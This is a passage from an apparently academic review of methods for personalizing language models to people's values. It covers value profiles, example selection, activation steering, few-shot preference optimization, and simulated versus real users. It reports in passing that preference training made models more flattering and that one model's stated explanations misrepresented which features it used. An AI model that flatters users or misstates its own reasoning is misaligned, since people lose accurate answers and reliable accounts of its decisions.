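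The advantage disappears with more real labels. With DPO, training on the probe's labels still worked better than training on 1,000 human labels for four of the five models, but worse than training on 2,500 for all five. A group that can label a few thousand pairs is therefore better off training on them directly. In a small check, human judges preferred DPO models trained on all 50,000 human labels to those trained on the probe's labels in 61 to 65 percent of comparisons. The probe's labels worked better with IPO, a variant of DPO that tolerates labeling errors.

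These tests mostly concern general preferences, but Galatolo and Beloucif also tried the method on PRISM participants from Africa aged 18 to 24. They trained the probe on 500 of the group's labels, then compared a model trained on the probe's labels with one trained on all the group's own labels. They used numerical representations of the texts to measure how similar each model's answers were to responses from the group's data. The first model's answers were closer in six of eight cases in the results table, though the paper's text gives the number as seven. This similarity can reflect subject and style as much as values, and people in one age band across a whole continent are unlikely to share the same views.

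The PRISM data also suggest starting from a pretrained model. In pretrained models, the activations for chosen and rejected responses had clearly different averages. Instruction and preference training removed most of that difference, though it tended to increase the difference on standard datasets. The reduction on PRISM fits the *Spectrum Tuning* result that instruction tuning makes models worse at learning what a particular person or group thinks.

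Galatolo and Beloucif found that the probe's mistakes on two of the standard datasets were concentrated in pairs of responses with similar lengths, where they consider the preference most subjective. The probe may have been relying on length in the other pairs. If so, the 50,000 labels would mostly teach a model what answer length a group prefers, and would be least reliable where two responses of the same length take different positions.

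## Describing a person or group in the prompt

A description of a person in the prompt can consist of demographic labels, some of their past judgments, or a value profile. Anyone can read such a description, whereas a user vector is a list of numbers that the person it represents can't read or correct.

### Labels, past judgments and value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how well each kind of description predicts a person's judgments. They prompted one language model, the encoder, with some of a person's judgments to write a profile of the values that would explain them. Another model, the decoder, uses the profile to predict the person's answer to a new question. For example, when predicting whether someone would call it moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92 percent if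 the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94 percent if it put the collective good first.

The researchers left the encoder's weights alone, partly to keep the profiles in ordinary language. They did train the decoder, but only on other people's judgments, so nothing in it changes for a new person. They trained a separate decoder for each kind of description and one that received no description at all. The information in a description is the amount by which it reduces the average loss on new people's answers:

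$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x, d)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the person's actual answer and $d$ is the description. The measure counts only information that the decoder can use. If a description raises the decoder's probability for the actual answer from 40 to 50 percent, it adds $\log_2(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.32$ bits.

The main results come from four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings each, covering US opinion questions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgments. Each "rater" in the moral dataset is a value, right or duty, so only the other three have real people as raters.

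Past judgments were the most informative description in all four datasets. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 percent of that information. Profiles from two smaller encoders helped on three datasets but not on toxicity. Demographic labels added little on hate speech and toxicity, and did better than profiles only on the opinion questions, where political affiliation predicted many answers. Adding labels to a profile generally improved the predictions.

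Examples in the prompt worked much better here than in most of the opinion-survey experiments, probably because the decoder started as a pretrained model and then learned to use this kind of input.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested how well a few shared profiles could replace individual ones. They assigned each person to the shared profile that best fitted their past judgments. Two profiles kept 60 percent of the usable information on toxicity and 51 percent on the opinion questions, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. On the opinion questions, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives, although the encoder received no information about anyone's politics. On toxicity, the clusters cut across demographic groups and differed mainly in how much offensive language people tolerated. A group label can therefore substitute for information about people's values only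 on topics where they disagree along the lines of that label.

A profile is still a guess, and the encoder might wrongly write that the resident who objects to enforcement cameras cares about vehicle access. She could at least notice the mistake and fix it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles, but they leave it to future work to ask people whether they feel well represented.

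The name "value profile" can also mislead, because a profile can include tastes in writing. When the researchers grouped people by their choices in PRISM conversations, the shared profiles contained phrases such as "Appreciates simplicity" and "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers".

### Choosing examples that reflect a group's norms

Past judgments carry the most information, so the obvious approach is to put them in the prompt. A group may have hundreds, so the system has to choose among them, usually by picking the examples whose prompts are most similar to the new one.

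*SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing examples by more than their similarity to the user's prompt. It gives the case of a user who asks, "Should I believe in God?" The most similar stored prompt asks for the pros and cons of religion, and its preferred response lists some of each. Another stored prompt asks whether to lie to a friend to spare their feelings, and its preferred response declines to make personal decisions. The question about lying is the better guide for a group that feels strongly that an assistant should stay out of personal decisions, even though it has nothing to do with religion, but similarity alone would choose the religion example for every group.

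*SPICA* takes the group's own ratings into account in four steps.

1. Members of the group rate several responses to each stored prompt from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate). The responses cover five ways of answering: refusing, giving brief facts, giving detailed facts, presenting several perspectives, and offering an opinion.
2. For each stored prompt, the system calculates whether members agree with one another (stability) and whether they care which response the assistant gives (contrast).
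3. It combines these measures with similarity to predict how far the group's ratings for the stored prompt would differ from its ratings for the new one. A regression on past ratings sets the weights, and the system picks the prompts with the smallest predicted difference.
4. It adds the chosen examples to the model's input. One version shows only a highly rated response, and another also shows a poorly rated one for contrast.

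If $r_p(x,y)$ is person $p$'s rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the two measures are

$$\text{stability}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\mathrm{Var}_p\, r_p(x,y)\right], \qquad \text{contrast}(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\mathrm{Var}_y\, r_p(x,y)\right]$$

Suppose two members rate a refusal and an opinion for each stored prompt. On the pros and cons of religion, one rates the refusal 3 and the opinion 4, and the other does the reverse. Stability is −0.25 and contrast is 0.25, so the members disagree, but neither has a strong preference. On lying to a friend, both rate the refusal 5 and the opinion 1. Stability is 0, the highest possible value, and contrast is 4, so these ratings are much clearer evidence of a norm.

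*Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, contains the full human evaluation. The researchers divided Americans into four groups by party and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. In total, 544 people rated responses to prompts from PRISM, and another 120 judged the final outputs on new prompts. The table gives the change in GPT-4o's average rating on the five-point scale, relative to its answers without examples.

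| Group | Examples chosen by similarity | *SPICA*, with contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Similarity-based examples made the answers slightly worse for both Republican groups, while *SPICA* improved them slightly for all four groups. But *SPICA* helped non-religious Democrats less than similarity-based examples did, and the difference between the methods was not significant across the four groups combined. *SPICA*'s improvement of 0.16 points over similarity was significant for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044) but not quite for religious ones (p = 0.051). Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for testing four groups. With Llama 3 8B, the examples had almost no effect.

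The comparison also changed both how examples were chosen and which responses the model saw. The similarity baseline showed the model only the best-rated response, while this version of *SPICA* showed good and bad responses together, so the new way of choosing examples may not account for all of the improvement. The design guaranteed only two ratings per group for each stored prompt, which is very few for estimating how much a group agrees. More ratings might make the method work better, but the evidence so far supports only a small benefit.

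### Scoring responses against a target profile

In the methods above, the language model reads a description and decides how to use it. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model only to score responses and a fixed rule to choose among them, a method it calls few-shot comparative regression.

The person's values take the form of a target profile, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute, such as care or respect for authority. For each attribute, the language model sees a definition, five scored examples from similar situations, and all the candidate responses together. It writes a short explanation and then a score for each response. The system picks the response whose scores lie closest to the target:

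$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \sqrt{\sum_k \left(s_k(y) - t_k\right)^2}$$

where $s_k(y)$ is the response's score on attribute $k$ and $t_k$ is the target.

Suppose someone asks whether to tell the boss that a colleague with a sick parent has been leaving work early. Ana's targets are 0.83 for care and 0.50 for authority, and Ben's are the reverse.

| Reply | Care | Authority | Distance from Ana's target | Distance from Ben's target |
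|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell your boss. The rules apply to everyone." | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| "Talk to your colleague first." | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The system advises Ana to talk to the colleague and Ben to tell the boss. The replies' scores don't depend on who is asking, so the system can store them and reuse them for a third person without running the language model again.

Ben's target of 0.50 for care means that he wants a reply that scores 0.50, not that care matters half as much to him as it could. Because the rule chooses the response nearest the target, it penalizes a more caring reply as much as a less caring one. A factorized reward model would penalize extra care only if the weight on care were negative. Someone indifferent to care has to leave it out of the target, because a target of 0 favors replies that go against care.

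Adams and colleagues tested the method on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of moral questions from Reddit with chatbot replies. Three crowd workers annotated each reply with a rule about right and wrong, the moral foundations the rule involves (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity), and whether the reply agrees with the rule. The researchers turned these annotations into scores and counted a choice as correct if it was the reply whose scores were closest to the target. They ran the same test on HelpSteer2, where the attributes are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

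| Benchmark | Model | Target described in the prompt | Few-shot comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

An accuracy of 58 percent on moral questions is modest, since guessing between two replies would be right half the time. A much larger model barely improved it but added more than nine points on HelpSteer2, whose attributes concern quality and style. Model size is evidently not the main obstacle on the moral questions. Three annotators may be too few to give reliable moral scores, which would limit any method's accuracy.

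The target profiles were random combinations of numbers rather than profiles of real people, so the experiment tests whether the method can follow a profile, but not whether six numbers can represent what someone values. The method's clearest advantage is in following unusual profiles. When the target was low on every attribute, a model given the target in its prompt still tended to favor replies with high scores, while the fixed distance rule showed much less of this bias.

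### Steering a model's activations

Developers can also adapt a model without changing its weights by using activation steering, which adds a direction, a list of numbers associated with some value or perspective, to the model's activations while it writes. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, report that steering with only 50 labeled samples consistently beat prompting, with or without examples. Steering also reduced false alarms in tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation, and brought the model's answers closer to those of different demographic groups.

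Steering directions for different values often overlap, so steering a model toward one value can also change how much it emphasizes the others. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, using climate questions and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. Another language model compared steered and unsteered answers and judged which emphasized each value more. The net effect is how often the steered answer won on the requested value, minus how often it won on the others.

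Simple steering of a 3B Llama model had a net effect of 5.9 percentage points. A correction that removes the overlap between directions raised this to 14.0. Most of the gain came from weakening the other values. The steered answer's win rate on them fell from 49.4 to 42.9 percent, while its win rate on the requested value rose only from 55.2 to 56.8 percent. This is useful for someone who wants one value to stand out, but less useful for someone who wants to read more about social justice and no less about costs. On an 8B model, the best corrected version had a net effect of only 6.0 points.

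An ordinary instruction to emphasize the value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from that of corrected steering. Combining the two had a net effect of 27.7 points, so steering looks more useful as an addition to a prompt than as a replacement for one.

### How well models represent online communities

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about broad groups, such as political parties and demographic groups. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested models on much narrower groups, using 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a profile of a community and had to predict which of about four comments its members had rated most highly. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. GPT-4o scored 39 percent and Grok-4 37 percent. These models date from 2025 or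 earlier, so newer ones may do better. Reddit votes also depend on things like timing and humor, so no description of a community's values could predict them perfectly.

Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. This is a serious limitation because general-purpose models serve small communities with unusual norms badly by default. Models did worst when the prompt gave only basic information about a community, better with a written summary, and best with raw conversations, which fits the finding that past judgments contain more information than a profile made from them.

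Predicting the whole distribution of votes was even harder. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the real distributions on average, but its ranking of the comments was almost unrelated to the community's (a rank correlation of 0.009). A model could produce this pattern by spreading its predictions almost evenly.

Some apparent successes also came from recognizing the topic. Given a question, some responses and the community's votes, GPT-4o identified the right community 84 percent of the time. Without the votes, it kept 92 percent of that accuracy, so it could mostly identify a community from the topic without knowing its preferences.

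### When the score hides the reasons

A model may correctly predict the choices of the resident who objects to cameras but be wrong about her reasons. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in organizations' decisions. They fitted one logistic regression to an organization's past decisions and another to a language model's decisions on the same cases. Each regression assigns a weight to every recorded feature of a case, such as a long delay in a trial. They then compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the sets have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions. The weights only summarize which features predict a decision, and can miss reasons that nobody recorded.

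In 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the similarity between a model's feature weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84 across ten models. Models with more similar weights also predicted the court's rulings more accurately. Describing the court's weights in the prompt helped several of the models that had started far from them, raising GPT-5.4-nano's similarity from −0.21 to about 0.70.

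Accuracy was much less informative in a study of German consumer credit, where two models with similar accuracy treated applicants very differently. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the historical credit ratings in 52.5 percent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 48.3 percent, but DeepSeek approved 5.5 percent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent. They must have disagreed about at least 62.5 percent of applicants. Both accuracies were close to chance, so neither model had learned the bank's policy.

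When the prompt described the bank's policy, the models on average gave more weight to an applicant's checking account and the length of the loan. But four of the five gave less weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which the historical decisions had taken into account. The models may have been avoiding discrimination, or they may have been poor at following the policy. Matching the bank more closely would not necessarily have been an improvement here.

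A model's explanation is not a reliable guide to which features it used. When the prompt included the bank's policy, the weight Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to foreign-worker status fell from 0.15 to 0.03, yet the model labeled that status highly important for 56.8 percent of applicants.

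## Training on simulated users and testing on real ones

The surest way to learn whether a profile or a few examples helped someone is to show them the result and ask, but this is slow and hard to repeat. PRISM records what 1,500 people thought of certain responses, but those people haven't rated the new responses that a new method produces. Many researchers therefore use simulated users, which are language models prompted to answer as a person matching a given description. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that feedback from language models costs a fiftieth as much as feedback from crowdworkers. Simulated users also let different research groups compare their methods under the same conditions.

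### An early population of simulated users

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built a testbed of 1,586 personas, which are written descriptions of invented people. They started from individual records in a US census survey and added personality traits, values and quirks. GPT-4 filled in details such as lifestyle and flagged profiles that contradicted themselves. From PRISM, they took 3,868 prompts that seemed likely to divide opinion, and paired them with personas at random so that a model couldn't guess someone's views from the topics they raised.

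For each comparison, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one. The rewritten answer counts as the persona's choice. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96 percent of the time. The dataset has 200 comparisons per persona, or 317,200 in total.

In this design, the preferred answer is always the rewritten one, so a reward model might predict many choices by detecting signs of a rewrite, without using the persona.

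Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 people to check the simulation. Each read one of 20 personas and chose between responses to 10 questions as that persona would. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If GPT-4 and a person each pick each option half the time, a kappa of 0.7 means they agree on 85 percent of questions.

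But the 80 people answered as a persona rather than for themselves. If the persona is a retired farmer, and the participant's and GPT-4's answers both reflect an assumption that retired farmers oppose car-free streets, the answers will agree whether or not the assumption is true. The check shows that people's and models' interpretations of a persona description are similar. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback may not match real human preferences, and that their personas cover only the United States.

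### Training a model to use a few comparisons

Singh and colleagues' few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) uses simulated users for training as well as testing. It treats each user as a separate task. At every training step, the researchers pick a user, put a few of that user's comparisons into the prompt, and train the model on a different comparison from the same user. Group Preference Optimization splits a group's survey answers in a similar way, but FSPO trains the language model itself, so the model can write responses as well as score them.

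The version with the best results minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x, D_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x, D_u)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x, D_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x, D_u)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

where $u$ is a training user, $D_u$ is the set of comparisons in the prompt, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected responses to a new prompt $x$. The model under training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before this stage. The two logarithms measure how much more likely each response has become since then. Training pushes the gap between them toward $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values the researchers tried, the target is 5, so the chosen response should gain on the rejected one by a factor of about 148 ($e^5$). This is the IPO objective, which aims for a fixed gap, whereas DPO always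 rewards a larger one.

Suppose the cyclist and the shopkeeper are both training users, and they make opposite choices between the same two letters. A model that ignored the comparisons in its prompt could do no better than rate the two letters equally. To reach the target for both users, it has to use the comparisons to work out whose choice it is predicting. If all the training users agreed, the model could reach the target without the comparisons and would not learn to adapt.

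Singh and colleagues also tried adding a step in which the model writes a description of the user from the comparisons, then answers using both the description and the comparisons. To train this step, they had the model write several descriptions and taught it to prefer the ones closest in meaning to the persona's actual description. Every simulated user comes with a persona description, but a developer training on real people would have to collect such descriptions.

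In one example, Singh and colleagues count the model's description of a user as a good match overall, though parts of it are wrong. The persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures, cares about long-term financial security and prefers traditional ways of learning. The description correctly includes an interest in experiences, but wrongly adds that she likes to learn through them. It contains little about travel or financial security, and it adds a love of nature and a concern for environmental sustainability, which aren't in the persona. When she asks about volunteering, the model's answer describes her as caring about sustainability and suggests community gardens and nature reserves first.

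### Making over a million preferences

Singh and colleagues generated about 1.38 million examples, including those held out for testing, for three kinds of task: writing reviews that are positive or negative and short or long, explaining something at a level that suits the user's education, and answering everyday questions for 1,500 personas. The main results come from the third, called Roleplay.

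Each Roleplay persona began with an age, a gender and a location. GPT-4o wrote some questions that anyone might ask and others tied to a trait, such as questions about retirement for older people. To get candidate responses that differed, the researchers asked a model for several viewpoints on a question, then for a response from each viewpoint. Ordinary sampling from one model gave responses with an average similarity of 0.94, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Using viewpoints and several models reduced this to 0.71.

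The short descriptions made labeling difficult because they often didn't determine which response the persona would prefer, so the researchers rewrote the personas.

1. GPT-4o reads a persona and two responses to a question, and chooses the one the persona would prefer.
2. If the description doesn't settle the choice, GPT-4o picks a response at random and adds a detail that would justify it. For example, a question about digital marketing led to a note that a 22-year-old woman in Asia "prefers hands-on experiences".
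3. After many such additions, a model labels all of the persona's comparisons again using the finished description.

The researchers measured the effect by having GPT-4o label the same comparisons repeatedly. The entropy of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are, fell from 0.64 nats (equivalent to a 66–34 split) to 0.13 nats (97–3).

Real people are rarely as consistent as these simulated users. When each choice has an entropy of 0.13 nats, eight choices can carry about 6.5 bits of information about a user, compared with 2.2 bits when a fifth of choices are errors. A model trained on such consistent users may give far too much weight to a single choice by someone who was tired or didn't much care.

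The rewriting removes some inconsistencies that real people have. Singh and colleagues treat a persona's preference for vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another as an inconsistency to fix, but plenty of people like both. On questions of value, the equivalent might be the wheelchair user, who wants quieter streets and also wants cars to reach her door. A persona that always favored quiet or always favored car access would misrepresent her.

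Two other steps make the simulated population tidier. The researchers had the labeling model judge each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if its choice changed. This removes a known bias toward whichever response comes first, but it probably also removes many close calls. They also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, so that the model could transfer what it learned from one user to another. That makes sense for training, but the method remains untested on the sharpest disagreements.

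Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices guard against stereotypes, since they can give a persona tastes that the language model would not have predicted. That is reasonable for the choices GPT-4o left to chance. But when GPT-4o treated a woman's age and country as enough to determine her preference, the labels reflected its assumptions about such women.

### Why the baseline matters

The table shows the Roleplay results on simulated users whom the model had not seen in training. GPT-4o read the persona's description and chose between each method's response and one from the base model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

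| Method | What it receives about the user | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Comparisons | 63.2% |
| VPL | Comparisons | 67.3% |
| Ordinary preference training | Nothing | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Comparisons | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | Comparisons | 90.3% |
| Base model with the persona's actual description | Full description | 90.9% |

Ordinary preference training pools everyone's comparisons and gives every user the same response to a given question. It still beat the base model 72.4 percent of the time, so most of FSPO's lead over the base model could come from qualities that nearly all the simulated users liked. VPL beat the base model two-thirds of the time, which is less often than ordinary preference training did, even though ordinary training uses no information about individual users. Comparing VPL only with the base model would have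 missed this shortfall.

A method therefore has to beat a model trained on the same data without information about who made each choice to show that it personalizes. FSPO does, although Singh and colleagues don't report a direct comparison, so the margin has to be estimated with the Bradley-Terry model. The odds of beating the base model are 4.7 to 1 for FSPO and 2.6 to 1 for ordinary training, which implies that FSPO would win about 64 percent of contests between them. With the written description, it would win about 78 percent.

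This advantage depends on having enough data. FSPO's win rate was 65.7 percent with one comparison in the prompt, 69.3 with two, 72.1 with four and 82.6 with eight. With four comparisons, it only equaled the model that ignores the user. It also did worse than that model when trained on a quarter of the training comparisons (69.5 percent).

The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the personas both when they made the training labels and when they scored the results. The win rates show that FSPO can recover the preferences GPT-4o assigns to a described person, which may differ from what real people want.

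### Asking real people

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO with 50 real people, divided evenly by gender and continent. Each participant chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and these choices went into FSPO's prompt. For 11 more questions, participants chose between a response from FSPO and one from another model. FSPO won 68.2 percent of comparisons with the base model and 72.3 percent with a model trained to imitate responses from the same dataset, which expressed a range of viewpoints.

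The researchers controlled for style better than many studies do. They asked the base model for responses of about the same length as FSPO's, in paragraphs without special formatting, and compared responses that covered the same number of viewpoints.

The study with real people did not compare FSPO with ordinary preference training. With simulated users, ordinary preference training beat the base model more often (72.4 percent) than FSPO did with real people (68.2 percent), so the human result could in principle come entirely from improvements that everybody liked. The study also did not test few-shot prompting, VPL, or a version of FSPO that received another participant's choices. That last comparison would have shown whether people's own choices made a difference.

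The human study also provides evidence about tastes but little about values, because Singh and colleagues deliberately left out value-laden questions. They asked for recommendations, such as a good podcast or something to do at the weekend, where amplifying a user's existing preferences would do little harm. They reasonably warn that the same method could create echo chambers if developers used it on political questions.

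In an appendix, Singh and colleagues report one test on more contentious material. They trained FSPO on PRISM and used it to predict which response people had preferred. It was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 61.7 percent for ordinary preference training. The test has the right baseline and uses choices that real people made, many in conversations about values or controversies. But the researchers describe it in a single paragraph that doesn't give the number of comparisons in the prompt. The test also measures only how well FSPO predicts choices between existing responses, not whether people would like the responses it writes.

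### A larger test with the missing baseline

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, supplied the comparison that FSPO's human study lacked, though for a different method. They brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four models at once without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged
- the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings
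- a personalized version, which also learned a user vector from each person's ratings
- an 8B or 70B Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

The conversations covered the same three kinds of subject as in the original study, plus the participant's emotional wellbeing.

| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating after the conversation, relative to the unchanged model (0–100 scale) |
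|---|---|---|
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unchanged | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training provided about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalization added 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain. When participants ranked the models after talking to them, the rankings of the two trained models did not differ significantly.

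The personalized model had trained on each participant's own ratings (about 46 per person across PRISM as a whole), so this was not a few-shot test, and the model had more data on each person than FSPO usually does. On the other hand, pooled training may already adapt to people through the questions they ask. If people who ask about prayer tend to like one kind of answer, the pooled model can learn to give it without knowing who is asking. The poor result for descriptions may also be due more to the small size of these models than to prompting itself, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with more capable models.

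Part of the improvement came from style. Each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and both trained models wrote longer responses. After adjusting for length, the personalized model kept a significant lead over the unchanged one, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. Participants also gave higher ratings to responses that were specific, flattering or friendly, and training made the models more of all three. Taking clear positions had no detectable effect on ratings. These results make such ratings less reliable as evidence about values, since an assistant that agrees too readily may seem well matched to everybody.

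### How far simulated users depart from real ones

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details, their description of their values and their account of how an AI system should behave. In one version, it ranked the four models after reading the participant's actual conversations, and in the other, after holding its own.

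The simulated users' average scores for the four models correlated with those of the human participants at 0.98 or above, although the version given the real conversations reversed the top two models. The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals than averages. The last column of the table converts the researchers' rank correlations into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

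| Source of the ranking | Same favorite as the participant | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 40% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings in the same trial | 69% | 79% |

A developer could therefore use simulated users like these to learn that training works better than prompting, but they would be a poor way to learn whether a response suits the cyclist in particular, which is what personalization researchers need to know.

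FSPO's 82.8 percent on PRISM also looks surprisingly high compared with the bottom row, where people who rated and ranked the same four conversations agreed with themselves on only about 79 percent of pairs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since many PRISM pairs come from very different models and may be easier to tell apart, but the result deserves independent replication.

The simulated users also talked differently from the human participants. They brought up well-worn subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, while some of the humans raised abortion, immigration to the UK, or Israel and Palestine. The simulated users flattered the assistant far more, wrote polished prose rather than fragments, and closely resembled one another. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45 percent of the time and the model in the last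 position best 7 percent of the time. The human participants only slightly preferred the last position.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a short profile contains little information about a person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real Americans from much longer profiles, putting each person's answers to more than 500 questions into the prompt. They then compared the people with their twins in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes.

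| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and random answers score 0.629. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. With the extra answers, the twins reflected differences between people somewhat better, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

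Earlier studies of digital twins had reported more encouraging figures, such as 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues point out that these studies didn't compare the twins with simpler personas. As with FSPO's human study, a good score means little until we know what a model would score without information about the individual.

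The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of twins built only from demographic details than to those of the people they represented, which suggests the model was relying on stereotypes. The correlation was lower on political questions, and accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, so simulated users may be least reliable where personalizing to values matters most. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't solve the problem, and the highest correlation of any version was 0.23.

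Not every study finds the same gaps between groups. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) built personas from the past answers of people in a Dutch survey panel and tested them on the same people's later answers. It reports broadly stable performance across gender, age and type of household.

Simulated users can also make a system look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on tasks in which a user needs help from an AI agent. The simulators cooperated too readily and rarely showed frustration or confusion, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback. Giving a model examples of someone's past reactions doesn't necessarily make its judgments accurate. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026)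 tested whether four language models, given six such examples, could predict whether real users would like parts of a personalized research report. The models did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

Despite these problems, simulation remains common. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a study of real conversations, warns that existing benchmarks may overestimate what personalized systems can do. Many studies also don't make clear whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies and found that 43 percent aimed at an undifferentiated general population and only 35 percent explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

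To make simulated users more faithful, *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) trained a model to write better descriptions of users from their conversations, with GPT-5.4 mini scoring how closely each simulation resembled the original user. The researchers checked those scores by comparing pairs of simulations themselves. They agreed with GPT-5.4 mini 80.5 percent of the time when its scores were one point apart, and 97.4 percent when they were three or more points apart. But the researchers were judging strangers' conversations, so their agreement is evidence that a simulation sounds like a particular person, not that it would make the same choices.

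## Experiments in which the model asks the questions

The methods described so far use only the answers or choices a person has already given. If nobody asked a resident about enforcement cameras, her record may not show that she objects to them. An assistant could ask her, but it would have to choose good questions and use the answers well. Researchers tested the first method in this section on real people, but most of the later results come from simulated users.

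### Interviews by a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model interviews a person for a few minutes and then predicts that person's decisions. The aim is to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat{f}(s))\right]$$

averaged over people. Here $s$ is the record of what the person said, and $C(s)$ is the time and effort it cost them. The function $f$ gives the person's real decisions, $\hat{f}(s)$ gives the model's predictions from the record, and $A$ measures the average gap between them. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much a minute of someone's time matters compared with a wrong prediction. A questionnaire with 500 items might make the predictions excellent and still score badly, because few people would want to fill it in.

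Instead of calculating this quantity, GATE gives GPT-4 a description of the topic and the conversation so far, and instructs it to write whatever question would reveal the most. Each participant had five minutes and got only one kind of question. The researchers then compared how well the predictions matched people's decisions.

| Kind of question | Example on the ethics of stealing a loaf of bread | Main advantage or drawback |
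|---|---|---|
| Generated case | Is it ethical if you are starving and the bread would otherwise go to waste? | Can raise situations the person hasn't considered |
| Yes-or-no | Is it ethical if the bread is for a starving child? | Easy to answer, and can be more general than a single case |
| Open-ended | How do hunger and poverty affect whether it is ethical? | Draws out the most general views, but can be vague or hard to answer |

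People could reply to any of these in their own words. GPT-4 then read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each test case.

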